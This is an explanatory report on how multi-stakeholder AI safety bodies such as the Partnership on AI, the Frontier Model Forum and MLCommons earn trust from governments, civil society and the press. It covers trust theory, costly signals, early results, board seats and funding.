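# How multi-stakeholder AI safety bodies build trust with governments, civil society and the press

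## What multi-stakeholder AI safety bodies are and whose trust they need

A multi-stakeholder AI safety body is a standing organisation in which AI companies and at least one other sector share the work of making AI safer, or the decisions about how to do it. The other sector may be government, academia, the news media or civil society, which means groups outside government and business, such as rights organisations, consumer associations and unions. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, is among the oldest. The Frontier Model Forum, which several AI companies set up in 2023, was for AI companies only. In September 2026, press reports described plans by three laboratories for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

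These bodies can seldom compel anyone to act, so their guidance, tests and reports matter only as far as outsiders rely on them. They therefore depend on trust more than a regulator does, since a regulator can fine a company that thinks poorly of it. Outsiders have reason to be cautious, because the companies whose conduct is at issue usually supply much of the money and technical knowledge.

### Four kinds of body

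A multi-stakeholder body differs from similar organisations in which sectors belong to it and which of them make its decisions. If company executives consult rights groups but vote by themselves, they are running an industry body, an organisation whose members are all companies. The Frontier Model Forum fits that description. In their founding statement, the companies promised an advisory board of varied backgrounds and talks with civil society and governments, but said they would set up the charter, funding and executive board themselves. They also named the Partnership on AI among the "multi-stakeholder efforts" that the Forum would support, which suggests that they saw their own body as something else.

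Accounts differ on whether the Partnership on AI was founded by technology companies or by a broader coalition. Leibowicz (2025), in *Regulating Reality*, names Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM as its founders, with Apple joining in 2017. The Partnership on AI itself credits a coalition of people from technology companies, civil society and universities, and says that the companies initially supported it with multi-year grants. Its current make-up is less disputed. Leibowicz reports that it has more than 120 partner organisations, most of them from civil society, and a board that balances industry and public-benefit groups.

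The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement, convenes a consortium that also brings together different sectors. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members, and in March 2026 NIST reported more than 290 members (NIST, 2026). The agency, however, decides who joins and on what terms. It selects organisations with relevant technical capabilities, first come, first served, and each one signs a research agreement with it (NIST, 2026). The agreement must name every individual who takes part, including those who help only informally.

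An expert panel also brings together people of different backgrounds, but they serve for their expertise, not as delegates of an employer or a cause. The 40 members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from academia, the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The members' expertise did not prevent dispute over the panel, and the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

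| Kind of body | AI example | Founder and year | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body | Partnership on AI | Technology companies, or a coalition across sectors (accounts differ); 2016 | Over 120 organisations, most from civil society | Issues voluntary guidance |
| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; 2023 | Companies only | Coordinates members' work on safety; no legal powers |
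| Consortium convened by a government | NIST AI Consortium | NIST; at work since January 2024, under its present name since May 2026 | Over 290 organisations | Joint research on measurement, under agreements with NIST |
| Panel of experts | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly; 2025 | 40 individuals, in post until February 2029 | Writes an annual scientific assessment |

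A body's description of itself as "multi-stakeholder" is weak evidence of how it works. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* notes that organisers in that older field applied the word to a broad range of processes, some of them not very open or participatory. The article also warns against assuming that all such processes are undemocratic or captured (bent towards the interests of the companies they should restrain) because some are. It recommends scoring a process on several independent criteria instead of applying a yes-or-no label. That approach suits AI bodies well, since a body can have a balanced board and still leave every important decision to its members' engineers.

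### What each audience stands to lose

Trust is an outsider's willingness to rely on a body, and trustworthiness is whether the body deserves that trust. A body can have either without the other. Relying on a body requires trust only if it can go wrong, and it can go wrong in different ways for governments, civil-society groups and journalists.

A government may postpone a law if it believes a safety body is already managing AI's risks adequately. If it is wrong, it loses years in which it could have written the law and built up staff and knowledge by doing so. Meanwhile, companies grow and settle into practices that a later law must undo. Most of the harm falls on the public, who took no part in the arrangement.

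When a civil-society group joins a multi-stakeholder AI safety body, companies can point to it as a partner, and readers will rarely know whether it shaped a document or only attended the meeting. If the group discovers it had no influence, it can leave, but it cannot easily take back the credibility it has already given them. Its own supporters may also conclude that it has become too lenient with the companies.

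A journalist who trusts the wrong body risks publishing a false claim. A reporter who writes that independent testers found a model safe, when the testers were neither independent nor thorough, misleads readers and damages their own reputation, and other outlets may repeat the story before a correction appears. A journalist's exposure is usually shorter than a government's, often limited to a single article, but deadlines leave less time to check.

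### Grounds of trust and forms of legitimacy

In an influential 1995 account of trust in organisations, the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one cannot fully monitor or control. They traced it to three beliefs about that party: that it is competent in the matter at hand (ability), that it wishes the truster well apart from its own profit (benevolence), and that it follows principles the truster finds acceptable (integrity). People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which the scholars treated as a separate factor.

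An invented case shows why the distinction is useful. Five laboratories and five nonprofit groups form a body. It announces that it has tested whether each laboratory's newest model would help someone make biological weapons, and that every model passed. A health ministry has to decide whether to rely on the announcement.

To judge ability, the ministry would ask whether the testers understood both biology and machine learning, and whether they had enough access to the models to make the test a hard one. To judge benevolence, it would ask whose interests guided the work, since five of the ten members sell the products under test. To judge integrity, it would ask whether the body set the pass mark before it saw the scores, and whether it would have published a failure. A body can do well on one of these and badly on another. A body close to the laboratories may well be the most able, because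 the laboratories control access to the models, but the same closeness may lead the ministry to doubt its benevolence, and hiring more biologists would not remove that doubt.

Even if the ministry is satisfied on all these counts, it may still object that nobody gave the body the right to decide how much risk is acceptable. This objection concerns legitimacy, the acceptance that a body has the right to do what it does. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished legitimacy based on participation (people accept a decision because they had a part in it) from legitimacy based on results (people accept it because it solves their problem). Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, procedure, which depends on whether the process between participation and results is competent, open and accountable.

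Participation is the weak point in the invented case, because the people who would suffer in an outbreak did not choose the five nonprofit groups. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in *Democratising AI*, using the Partnership on AI as an example of a multi-stakeholder body whose self-selected participants give it only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. The invented body could address concerns about procedure by publishing its voting rules, its members' conflicts of interest and the reasons for its pass mark. Its results are harder to show, because success means that no attack happens, and an outsider cannot tell whether the test prevented one or nobody tried.

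### Why costly and checkable acts persuade

A trustworthy body can claim competence, goodwill and principle in a press release, and so can an untrustworthy one. The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973, for job applicants and employers, when an act does carry information. The act must cost more for those who lack the quality in question than for those who have it. Suppose that being believed is worth an amount B to an AI company. An act then separates careful companies from careless ones when

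cost to a careful company < B < cost to a careless company.

Careful and careless companies can both easily make a statement of principle, so both do, and the audience can't use it to tell them apart. A large donation does not solve this problem by itself, because ten million dollars costs a careless company as much as a careful one. It mainly shows that the donor had the money. A promise to delay any model that fails a safety test is more informative if somebody can hold the company to it, because a company that expects its models to pass gives up little by making the promise.

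Checking works through the same inequality. A false claim hurts the company only if someone exposes it. If exposure would cause a loss L and has probability p, the expected loss from lying is p × L, so lying stops being worthwhile once p is greater than B, the gain from lying, divided by L. With B at 10 and L at 50, the threshold is 20%. At a 10% chance of exposure, the company expects to lose 5 to gain 10, so a careless company lies. At 30%, it expects to lose 15, and its claim becomes worth believing. A company can also accept a check and make it meaningless by choosing the tester, limiting what the tester sees or controlling publication. These lower p, but the announcement looks the same from outside.

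Some evidence suggests that the public responds to acts that involve a sacrifice, although it comes from what people say they would do. In Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, an online survey of 1,000 US adults in August 2026, 55% said that slowing AI development to evaluate each release more carefully would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of those who use AI every day. The sample was not random, so the gap between the groups deserves more attention than the exact percentages.

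### How researchers measure trust

Most measures of trust come from asking people. Researchers can also observe behaviour, such as whether an agency shelves a draft rule, a group renews its membership, or reporters cite a body's findings without seeking a second source. Behaviour is closer to what trust means, but it can have causes other than trust. For example, an agency may shelve a rule because it lacks the votes to pass it.

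At least one survey has measured trust in a specific multi-stakeholder AI body, the Partnership on AI, though its results are now old. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire in September and October 2019. Each respondent was shown five organisations, drawn at random from a longer list, and rated how far they would trust each to act in the public's best interests if it were in a position to shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The Partnership on AI averaged 1.89, just short of "a fair amount of trust". Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2.0, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations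 1.74.

The score was respectable for a three-year-old organisation, but it measures less than it seems to. The question was about the public's best interests, so it measured perceived good intentions more than effectiveness, and respondents who thought the Partnership well-meaning but ineffective had no way to say so. Zhang and colleagues also replaced "don't know" answers with an overall mean, so the score does not show how many researchers had no view of the Partnership. The respondents were fellow researchers, some of whom worked in the industry, rather than the people such a body most needs to persuade.

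Polls of the American public are far more recent, but they are mostly about companies and government. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. It found that 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Since 2024, the share with little or no confidence in government regulation had risen from 54% to 74% among Democrats and those who lean Democratic, and fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency changed hands in between, so the answers probably reflect opinions of whoever is in office as well as of regulation.

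Question wording matters just as much. Pew's respondents doubted the government somewhat more than they doubted companies. Yet when Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* compared the government with a single company, Anthropic, as judge of whether an AI model is safe, the government was twice as trusted. People can have a low opinion of both and still prefer one as judge. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This leaves a large opening for a body that can provide independence, though it doesn't amount to an endorsement of any existing one.

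Just Capital asked more directly who should monitor AI safety. In its survey, 18% of adults and 29% of daily AI users chose an industry coalition, while 11% and 18% chose an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress. The published findings include no option in which civil society shares the decisions, so they don't show how much support such a body would have received.

Support from legislators and reporters also adds only limited credibility, because much of the public doubts them. In June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, 17% in newspapers and 9% in Congress. These figures do not generalise well to other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes people in Southeast Asia as consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, and people in North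 America and Europe as more sceptical.

A poll of this kind cannot establish whether a body deserves trust, or whether its actions changed anyone's mind. Measuring a change of mind would require questioning the same officials, campaigners and reporters before and after a particular action. Interviews at least reach the right people. Leibowicz interviewed 23 people. Thirteen came from companies, media organisations and civil-society groups that had taken part in two Partnership on AI projects. The other ten were policymakers from outside the projects, whom she included partly because they might be more critical. Hour-long interviews can bring out why someone relies on a body, which a scale from 0 to 3 cannot. But Leibowicz had worked on both projects herself, and several people she approached declined because of constraints from their employers.

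## How early visible results build credibility

A new safety body has no record that outsiders can use to judge its competence or good faith, but it can start one by finishing something small. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick popularised the term "small wins" for such steps in 1984. For an AI safety body, a small win is an early, limited and visible result that gives participants and outsiders a reason to rely on the body for more.

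### How the trust-building loop works

In *Nurturing collaborative relations* (2003), the management researchers Vangen and Huxham described how small wins could build trust between organisations, a model they called the trust-building loop. Huxham and Vangen's later article, *Doing Things Collaboratively*, explains it more simply. The two had spent 15 years working with partnerships as facilitators, consultants and trainers. They found that partners usually began with suspicion and often had not chosen each other, although many practitioners believed that partners must trust each other before they can work together.

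To start the loop, partners must form some expectation of what the others will do, based on reputation, past behaviour or a contract, and be willing to take a risk on it. They then choose a modest aim that they can probably achieve. If they achieve it, each has more reason to trust the others, and they can attempt something more ambitious together.

In the invented body of five laboratories and five nonprofit groups, the nonprofits at first suspect that the laboratories only want to borrow their names, and the laboratories fear leaks. A request at the first meeting to hand over unreleased models would fail. The members could instead start by writing a shared list of dangerous biology questions, which requires no company to reveal a secret. If a laboratory tried to weaken the list, the nonprofits would have lost only a few weeks. If the work went well, the members could put the questions to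 an old public model, then to a new model under a confidentiality agreement, and eventually let the nonprofits publish a failing result. A betrayal would do more harm at each step, but by then each side would know more about how the other behaves.

In *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008), the political scientists Ansell and Gash reviewed 137 cases of cooperation between governments and outside groups, from watershed councils to community policing. They described a cycle in which face-to-face talks, trust, commitment to the process, a shared understanding of the problem and early results strengthen one another. These early results, or small wins, can be products, but they also include joint fact-finding, in which opponents establish the facts together. Ansell and Gash argued that small wins matter most where the parties have a history of conflict, and that such parties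 probably should not start collaborating if they cannot foresee any.

The cycle also depends on how much the parties need one another. Ansell and Gash found that bitter opponents could cooperate if neither could get what it wanted alone. If a party can go to a court or a legislature instead, its threat to leave weakens everyone else's commitment. This is a problem for AI safety bodies because a laboratory can usually release its model whether or not the nonprofits on a joint committee agree.

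### When the goal is too large or too urgent

Some goals do not break down into useful intermediate steps. Suppose a body wants every leading laboratory to stop training models beyond a certain size. An agreement among two of five laboratories might achieve little, and it would penalise the two that kept it. For such ambitious goals, Ansell and Gash repeat Vangen and Huxham's advice that partners should explore the overall value of the collaboration together early. That may help the partners decide whether to continue, but it gives outsiders much less to see than early results would.

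Urgency causes a similar problem. Huxham and Vangen accept that the gradual approach does not apply when partners must reach a major objective immediately. The partners then have to form expectations and take large risks at the same time, while building trust in whatever other ways they can. A body that hopes to influence next month's model release may be in this position.

Huxham and Vangen also call the loop "inherently extremely fragile". When a partner reorganises, or one key person changes jobs, the trust that others had built with that partner can disappear. They therefore argue that relationships need constant maintenance, and they advise managers to avoid collaboration unless it offers a clear advantage. Practical guides have only partly adopted this caution. MITRE's *A Model of Collaboration*, a guide for public-private partnerships from a US nonprofit research organisation, recommends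 early wins and repeats the warning about ambitious goals, but it presents the loop more as settled advice than as a hypothesis.

### What a result tells people who were not in the room

The loop describes trust between people who have worked together. A minister or reporter has not taken part in that work and sees only its results, so the kind of result matters a great deal.

A report or set of guidelines is most useful to people who need wording they can reuse or cite. Legislative staff can borrow its definitions, and journalists can cite it as the position of a broad group. Civil-society groups that helped draft it know how much of their text was kept, but other groups cannot easily find out. Publishing a document also requires little of the member companies unless it obliges them to do something.

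A tool, such as a dataset or a safety test, persuades technical readers more readily because they can try it and look for faults. Government agencies that buy AI systems may find it useful for the same reason. It will be less persuasive to a rights group that objects to a use of AI altogether, since a more accurate measurement does not answer that objection.

A changed company practice should be the most convincing result to regulators and civil society, because the company gives something up to make the change. It is also the hardest result to prove. The company may be the only party that can see the change, and it might have made the same change without the body's influence.

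Some invented numbers show how far apart these results can be as evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a new body is serious. Guidance is cheap, so 90% of serious bodies publish some, and so do 80% of bodies that exist for publicity. After seeing guidance, the official should raise the estimate only to about 53%:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

If 60% of serious bodies persuaded a member to change a costly practice, compared with 10% of publicity bodies, a confirmed change would raise the estimated probability that a body is serious from 50% to 86%. Ten documents would raise it only to 76%, even on the generous assumption that each one is independent evidence.

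### A report on other people's algorithms

The Partnership on AI's first prominent result was its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in April 2019. The report covers software that estimates whether defendants will miss court or commit another offence if a judge releases them before trial. California's Senate Bill 10, which would have required such tools in pretrial decisions, prompted the work. The Partnership's staff wrote the report with suggestions or drafting from around 30 to 40 partner organisations. It describes serious problems with the tools' accuracy, validity and bias, and sets out ten requirements that jurisdictions should address before using the tools further. The staff believed that most jurisdictions had not met these requirements.

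VentureBeat, a technology news site, described the report as one of the Partnership's first public and declarative actions since its founding. The subject was unexpected for a body that large AI companies had helped to create. The site noted that Microsoft and Amazon's sales of facial recognition were attracting more headlines at the time. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, told the site that the choice was deliberate and that algorithmic bias in criminal justice was already a serious concern.

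The choice also made agreement easier. Specialist vendors, foundations and public agencies supplied the main pretrial tools, so most member companies could criticise them without changing anything they sold. That is sensible for a first project, but it limits what outsiders can infer about how these companies would respond to a report on their own products.

Even so, the group reached no consensus on the central question of whether courts should ever use such systems, though it did agree on the requirements, according to the homepage of Peter Eckersley, the computer scientist who helped convene it. Huxham and Vangen quote the manager of an urban regeneration partnership who saw the task as stating the aims "so that none of the parties can disagree". The Partnership's group seems to have done something similar, since opponents of the tools could read its ten requirements as a case against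 using them, and supporters could read them as a specification for better ones.

In its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), the philanthropy Arnold Ventures agreed with the principles in the Partnership's report within days of publication, while continuing to defend validated risk assessment. Its own tool was in use in 40 US jurisdictions, according to an article on InsideSources, a news and opinion site. The same article presented the report as the view of "Big Tech", although the Partnership had involved civil-society groups and academics.

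The report's effect on the law is harder to establish. When it came out, Senate Bill 10 was already on hold until a statewide vote, and voters rejected the bill in November 2020. The bail industry and some civil-rights groups had campaigned against it, so the result is weak evidence about the Partnership's influence. California did adopt a law in 2019 that matches part of the report. Senate Bill 36 requires agencies that use pretrial tools to validate them and report on them publicly (Judicial Council of California, 2024). However, more than 100 civil-rights and community groups had published similar demands in 2018, and legislators could have taken the idea from them. The report gave officials and reporters a usable text with broad technical support, but it is only slight evidence of a change in practice.

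### A competition that exposed the limits of detection

The Partnership's next project was closer to its members' business. In 2019 Facebook launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that recognises videos altered or generated with AI. The Partnership helped govern it, bringing in people from news organisations and civil society. More than 2,000 people entered, and Facebook released a large collection of videos that other researchers could use to train and test detectors.

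Facebook reported in 2020 that the winning software was correct about 65% of the time on previously unseen videos. A newsroom could hardly rely on software with that accuracy to decide whether footage of a war crime was genuine.

Leibowicz interviewed participants several years later and found that the project had still been useful to them. A media participant had concluded that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors", because forgers can adapt their videos to evade them. One civil-society participant was surprised by how little detection had improved since the challenge. Another had mainly learned that labels are limited, because telling viewers that AI has altered a video does not tell them whether it is misleading.

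This resembles the joint fact-finding that Ansell and Gash count as an early result. The companies, journalists and campaigners gained a more realistic view of what detection could do, which probably made later discussions easier. The achievement was less obvious to outsiders. Publishing a disappointing score can add to a body's credibility, because an organisation interested only in publicity has a reason to hide it. But this result would have been difficult to hide, because Facebook had announced a public competition with prizes.

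### A framework that required members to show their work

Partnership on AI launched the Synthetic Media Framework in February 2023 as a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build AI media tools, or that create or distribute content made with them. It covers transparency, consent, and the difference between responsible and harmful uses. Unlike most voluntary guidelines, it requires its supporters to publish something about how they apply it. According to the Partnership's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), each supporter had to write a case study.

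The case studies came out in rounds. The first 11 were about transparency, consent and the line between harmful and responsible use. In one, the BBC described using face-swapping to conceal interviewees' identities. Five more dealt with direct disclosure, meaning labels and other signals that show an audience how AI has altered or created what they see. The contributors included Adobe, OpenAI, Meta, TikTok and the human-rights organisation WITNESS. Partnership on AI (2025) reports that a final round covered Google and two civil-society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa. This brought the number of contributing supporters to 18, and the Partnership also contributed a case study about itself.

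Outsiders learn more from a case study than from a signature, because a case study commits an organisation to a specific account that employees, competitors and reporters can dispute. A campaigner, for example, can compare what a company wrote about its labels with what appears on its platform. The case studies also give other organisations practical examples to copy, and the Partnership used them to develop recommendations for policymakers.

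However, the supporters wrote the case studies about themselves. A company could choose a favourable example, and the framework did not require an independent test of whether its usual practice was equally good. In the annual report, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad praised the framework as "beneficial" for working out shared answers to global challenges, but she did not identify there anything that OpenAI did differently because of it. The supporters also faced pressure from elsewhere. Leibowicz notes that major AI companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023 about signals for AI-generated content, and that the European Union's AI Act requires labels on some synthetic media. A company that improved its labels in 2024 may have been responding to these as well as to the framework.

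Partnership on AI also lists citations of its work in three NIST documents and in publications from four other US government bodies, including the Department of Labor and the State Department. These citations concern its guidance in general, not only the framework. They show that officials found the material worth reading, which is an achievement for a body that issues voluntary guidance, but they don't show that agencies adopted its recommendations.

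To show that the framework had changed a company's practice, a case study would need to describe what the company did before it joined, what it changed and when. Someone outside the company would need to confirm the account. This would rule out the possibility that the company had merely described its existing habits, but it would not show why the company made the change.

### What participants said about trust

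Leibowicz looks most closely at how the last two projects affected relations between the people involved. She interviewed 13 participants, of whom seven worked in industry, three in media and three in civil society. She asked them and ten policymakers from North America and Europe what makes cooperation on synthetic media work, and grouped their answers into themes.

All the groups linked progress to trust and to honesty about what companies want. A media executive said that trust takes time, and that with enough of it people can "focus on solving problems, not taking corporate positions". A civil-society advocate thought conversations had to begin early and continue, so that people felt able to go beyond their institution's official view. Another civil-society participant valued the Partnership's position outside any one company. This person said that the Partnership has a financial interest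 in keeping Facebook happy but that there is "just enough distance", and that it would lose its identity if it did too much of the industry's work.

These remarks only partly fit the trust-building loop. They support the idea that trust grows through repeated joint work, but the people she quotes credit time and frank conversation, not publishing a finished product. Perhaps small wins help mainly by giving people a reason to keep meeting.

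Several policymakers valued guidance from a mixed group, especially if it arrived before they had to write rules. Others were more critical, and one dismissed voluntary commitments as "all bogus" and joked that companies send NIST Valentine's Day cards because it does not enforce its guidance. An industry participant with experience of such commitments agreed that they do not motivate action, but said they reveal the motives of the companies that sign. Good relations inside a project did not necessarily impress the people who would have to rely on its results.

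Participants remembered 2017 to 2022 as a time when they could prepare. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, governments and the press wanted answers quickly, and the slow conversations that build trust became harder to arrange. Leibowicz concludes that the Partnership's two projects had an impact because they built trust and mapped the field before this rush.

Her study is not designed to test that causal claim. She interviewed people once, after the events, and most of the evidence is their recollections. She also led both projects as a Partnership employee and knew many of the interviewees professionally. The Partnership had no editorial control over the research, which she did in her own time as a doctoral student at Oxford. Her involvement gave her access to details that an outsider would have struggled to get, and the blunt comments from policymakers suggest that she did not filter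 out criticism. But participants may have been more generous to a colleague than to a stranger, and people who found the projects worthless were less likely to be in the sample. Access Now, a digital-rights group, left the Partnership in 2020, after both the pretrial report and the deepfake challenge.

### A safety test for outsiders

In December 2024, MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released a benchmark called AILuminate. Company engineers, academics and civil-society experts worked on it together. It measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers across 12 types of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate and unqualified medical or legal advice.

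To grade a system, MLCommons sends it thousands of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then uses a set of language models to judge whether each response violates the benchmark's written standard. It compares the share of violations with that of a reference system built from openly available models. A system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are violations, "Very Good" if it produces less than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many, "Fair" if it produces between 1.5 and 3 times as many, and "Poor" if it produces more than 3 times as many.

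For example, if the reference system breaks the standard in 2% of its responses, a chatbot that breaks it in 2.8% would still be graded "Good", and one that breaks it in 0.9% would be graded "Very Good". The grade therefore depends on what was normal among existing models when MLCommons chose the reference. A school or hospital cannot judge from the grade whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

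Outsiders can inspect the method, run the published code and try a sample of the prompts. They cannot reproduce an official grade, because MLCommons keeps the main set of prompts secret so that companies don't train their models to pass. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders still have to trust the consortium to run the final test fairly.

MLCommons collects dues from its member companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose models it has graded. Its first results were only a weak test of its independence. Models from Anthropic and Microsoft received "Very Good", OpenAI's GPT-4o received "Good", and the only "Poor" went to a research model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Outsiders would have better evidence of its independence if it published an embarrassing grade for a large dues-paying member.

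Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which promotes AI testing, has since worked with MLCommons on a Chinese-language version of the test. The main criticisms concern what the test leaves out, and the developers raised several of them in their own technical report. The first version used single questions, whereas a determined user can wear down a chatbot's refusals over a long conversation. The test also doesn't examine what an AI agent does when it can act on its own. In addition, the models that judge the answers make mistakes. In 2025 MLCommons released a preliminary companion test with common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), and most of the models did worse on it.

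AILuminate is far more useful to a sceptical engineer or technical reporter than the Synthetic Media Framework, because it produces a grade that the company did not give itself. The framework deals better with questions that have no obvious pass mark, such as whether a person consented to the use of their face. Neither shows by itself that a company made its products safer in response.

### Whether early results cause trust

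The research behind the small-wins mechanism mostly shows that early results and trust occur together. Ansell and Gash planned a statistical analysis of their 137 cases but gave it up because the studies used different terms and left out too much information. Instead, they built a model from some of the cases and revised it against others. Few of the studies evaluated policy outcomes. Most looked at the process, such as whether people negotiated in good faith or reached agreement.

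Ansell and Gash reviewed 137 cases, but their evidence on small wins is more limited. They cite four works for the claim that collaboration is more likely when small wins are possible. They cite two more for the claim that these wins feed back into trust and commitment, and one of the two is Vangen and Huxham's article on the trust-building loop. Their definition also covers only forums that public agencies set up, so applying their findings to the Partnership on AI or MLCommons requires assuming that the findings hold for other kinds of forums. They offered the model as a hypothesis for others to test.

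Early results and trust could also occur together for other reasons. Partners who already trust each other find it easier to finish a first project, so the trust may come first. A capable director might produce both, or the threat of regulation might push companies to deliver quickly and treat campaigners well. Researchers are also more likely to hear about partnerships that survived than about those that collapsed after a promising first report.

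Laboratory experiments can separate these possibilities. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned groups of volunteers to versions of a game in which everyone gains only if every member contributes. The stakes were high from the start for some groups, jumped from low to high for others, and rose gradually for the rest. The groups whose stakes rose gradually cooperated most successfully once the stakes were high. Because assignment was random, existing trust or better leadership cannot easily explain the difference.

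This is good evidence that a gradual start can improve cooperation among participants, but much weaker evidence about whether it earns outsiders' trust. The volunteers saw exactly whether the others had contributed, so they didn't have to judge claims in a press release. They also had no shareholders or rival products to launch.

Ansell and Gash suggested studying real partnerships by surveying people before and after they collaborate, and by comparing similar groups that work under the same programme. An AI safety body could do both at modest cost. Before publishing a new test, it could ask officials, campaigners and reporters how far they would rely on its findings, then give a random half of them an early briefing and access to the test. A second survey a few months later, before the general release, would show whether trust had risen more among those who had seen the test early.

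## Who takes part, who pays and who leaves

A body takes years to produce useful results, but outsiders can look up its members, directors and funders as soon as it opens. From these they can guess whose interests will prevail when members disagree. The lists can also mislead, because some of the nonprofits named as members may not have attended a meeting for years, and a company without a board seat may pay most of the staff's salaries.

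### Seats, votes and vetoes

A seat lets someone attend and speak. A vote gives them a share in the decision, and a veto lets one person or bloc prevent it. Founders of new bodies like to announce who has a seat, but the voting rules are often in bylaws that few reporters read.

Suppose a board has seven company directors and seven nonprofit directors, and decides by simple majority. A proposal needs eight votes, so each side can block one by voting together but needs a vote from the other side to pass one. This veto is more useful to the companies, because if the board deadlocks over a call for them to stop selling a product, they can go on selling it. The nonprofits benefit from their veto mainly when the companies want the body to endorse something.

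The directors' influence also depends on what they vote on. If they approve the budget but never see a draft report, they have little control over what the body tells the public. A company that provides a third of the budget can have influence even without a director, because the staff know the body could lose that money if they offend the company.

### Who sits on the Partnership on AI's board

According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. The board began with six of each. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat, while Google and DeepMind shared one that rotates every year. The page gives no voting thresholds, so readers cannot tell from it how many directors can block a decision.

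Whether a board has equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors also depends on which organisations count as nonprofits. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which collects the body's tax filings, lists Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, as a director in 2017. At the time he worked at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit laboratory. Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) names 14 directors. Seven worked for companies, and six for foundations, universities and other nonprofit or public organisations. The other, Brittany Smith, worked for OpenAI, which the report lists under civil society. The board was therefore balanced only if OpenAI counted as a nonprofit. OpenAI had a nonprofit parent, but by then it was also selling ChatGPT subscriptions.

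Six directors joined the Partnership on AI's board in 2024. Its tax return for that year, *Form 990* (2026), lists 18 directors besides the chief executive. Judging by the employers given in the annual reports, nine come from companies and nine from other organizations only if OpenAI counts as a company. The rule on equal numbers is a real constraint, but outsiders can't check whether it is met without knowing how the Partnership classifies each director.

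"Nonprofit" is also much broader than "civil society". Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation was the founding vice-chair of the Partnership on AI's board, and Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation joined in 2024. An older governance page lists both foundations among the Partnership's funders. They have no AI products to protect, but they do not represent workers or people harmed by AI systems, so a balanced board could still include nobody who does. The Partnership partly filled this gap in 2025, when Christina Colclough, who specialises in workers' rights, became a director.

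The Partnership on AI's directors approve its strategy and new members, but they do not decide what individual projects conclude. The Partnership presents this as a safeguard because it prevents a company's director from rewriting an unwelcome report. The same limit prevents a nonprofit's director from insisting that such a report be written. The staff and the members who work with them therefore hold the influence over the text, and VentureBeat (2020) noted that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper.

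Two later changes gave outsiders and nonprofits a more prominent role. In 2025 the Partnership set up the SAIGE Council, a group of outside researchers who advise it on the independence and rigour of its work, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The council cannot overrule the board, so it will be easier to assess if it publishes its advice. In 2026 Jatin Aythora of the BBC replaced Apple's Jerremy Holland as chair, the Partnership announced. A chair from outside the large AI companies should reassure some critics, although the other directors can still outvote him.

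### Where the money comes from

For-profit partners make an annual contribution once the board accepts them. Nonprofit partners pay no dues, which lets small groups join but leaves companies and foundations to cover the costs.

The Partnership on AI reports that 53% of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. For 2024 it reports 80% from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources, so the corporate share seems to have fallen by 27 percentage points in a year. However, the same three 2024 percentages also appear for spending, so one set may be a copying error. In the tax return for 2024, about 7% of revenue came from sources other than donations, mostly rent, which is close to the 6% reported as "other". But the return does not separate companies from foundations, so it cannot confirm the 80%.

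If the 2024 shares are right and total revenue stayed at $9.0 million in 2025, corporate money fell from about $7.2 million to $4.8 million, while philanthropic money rose from $1.3 million to $4.2 million. A few large grants could explain much of the increase. US charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year a donor promises it, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a 2025 grant of $750,000 that runs for just over three years. A corporate share of 53% in one year is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

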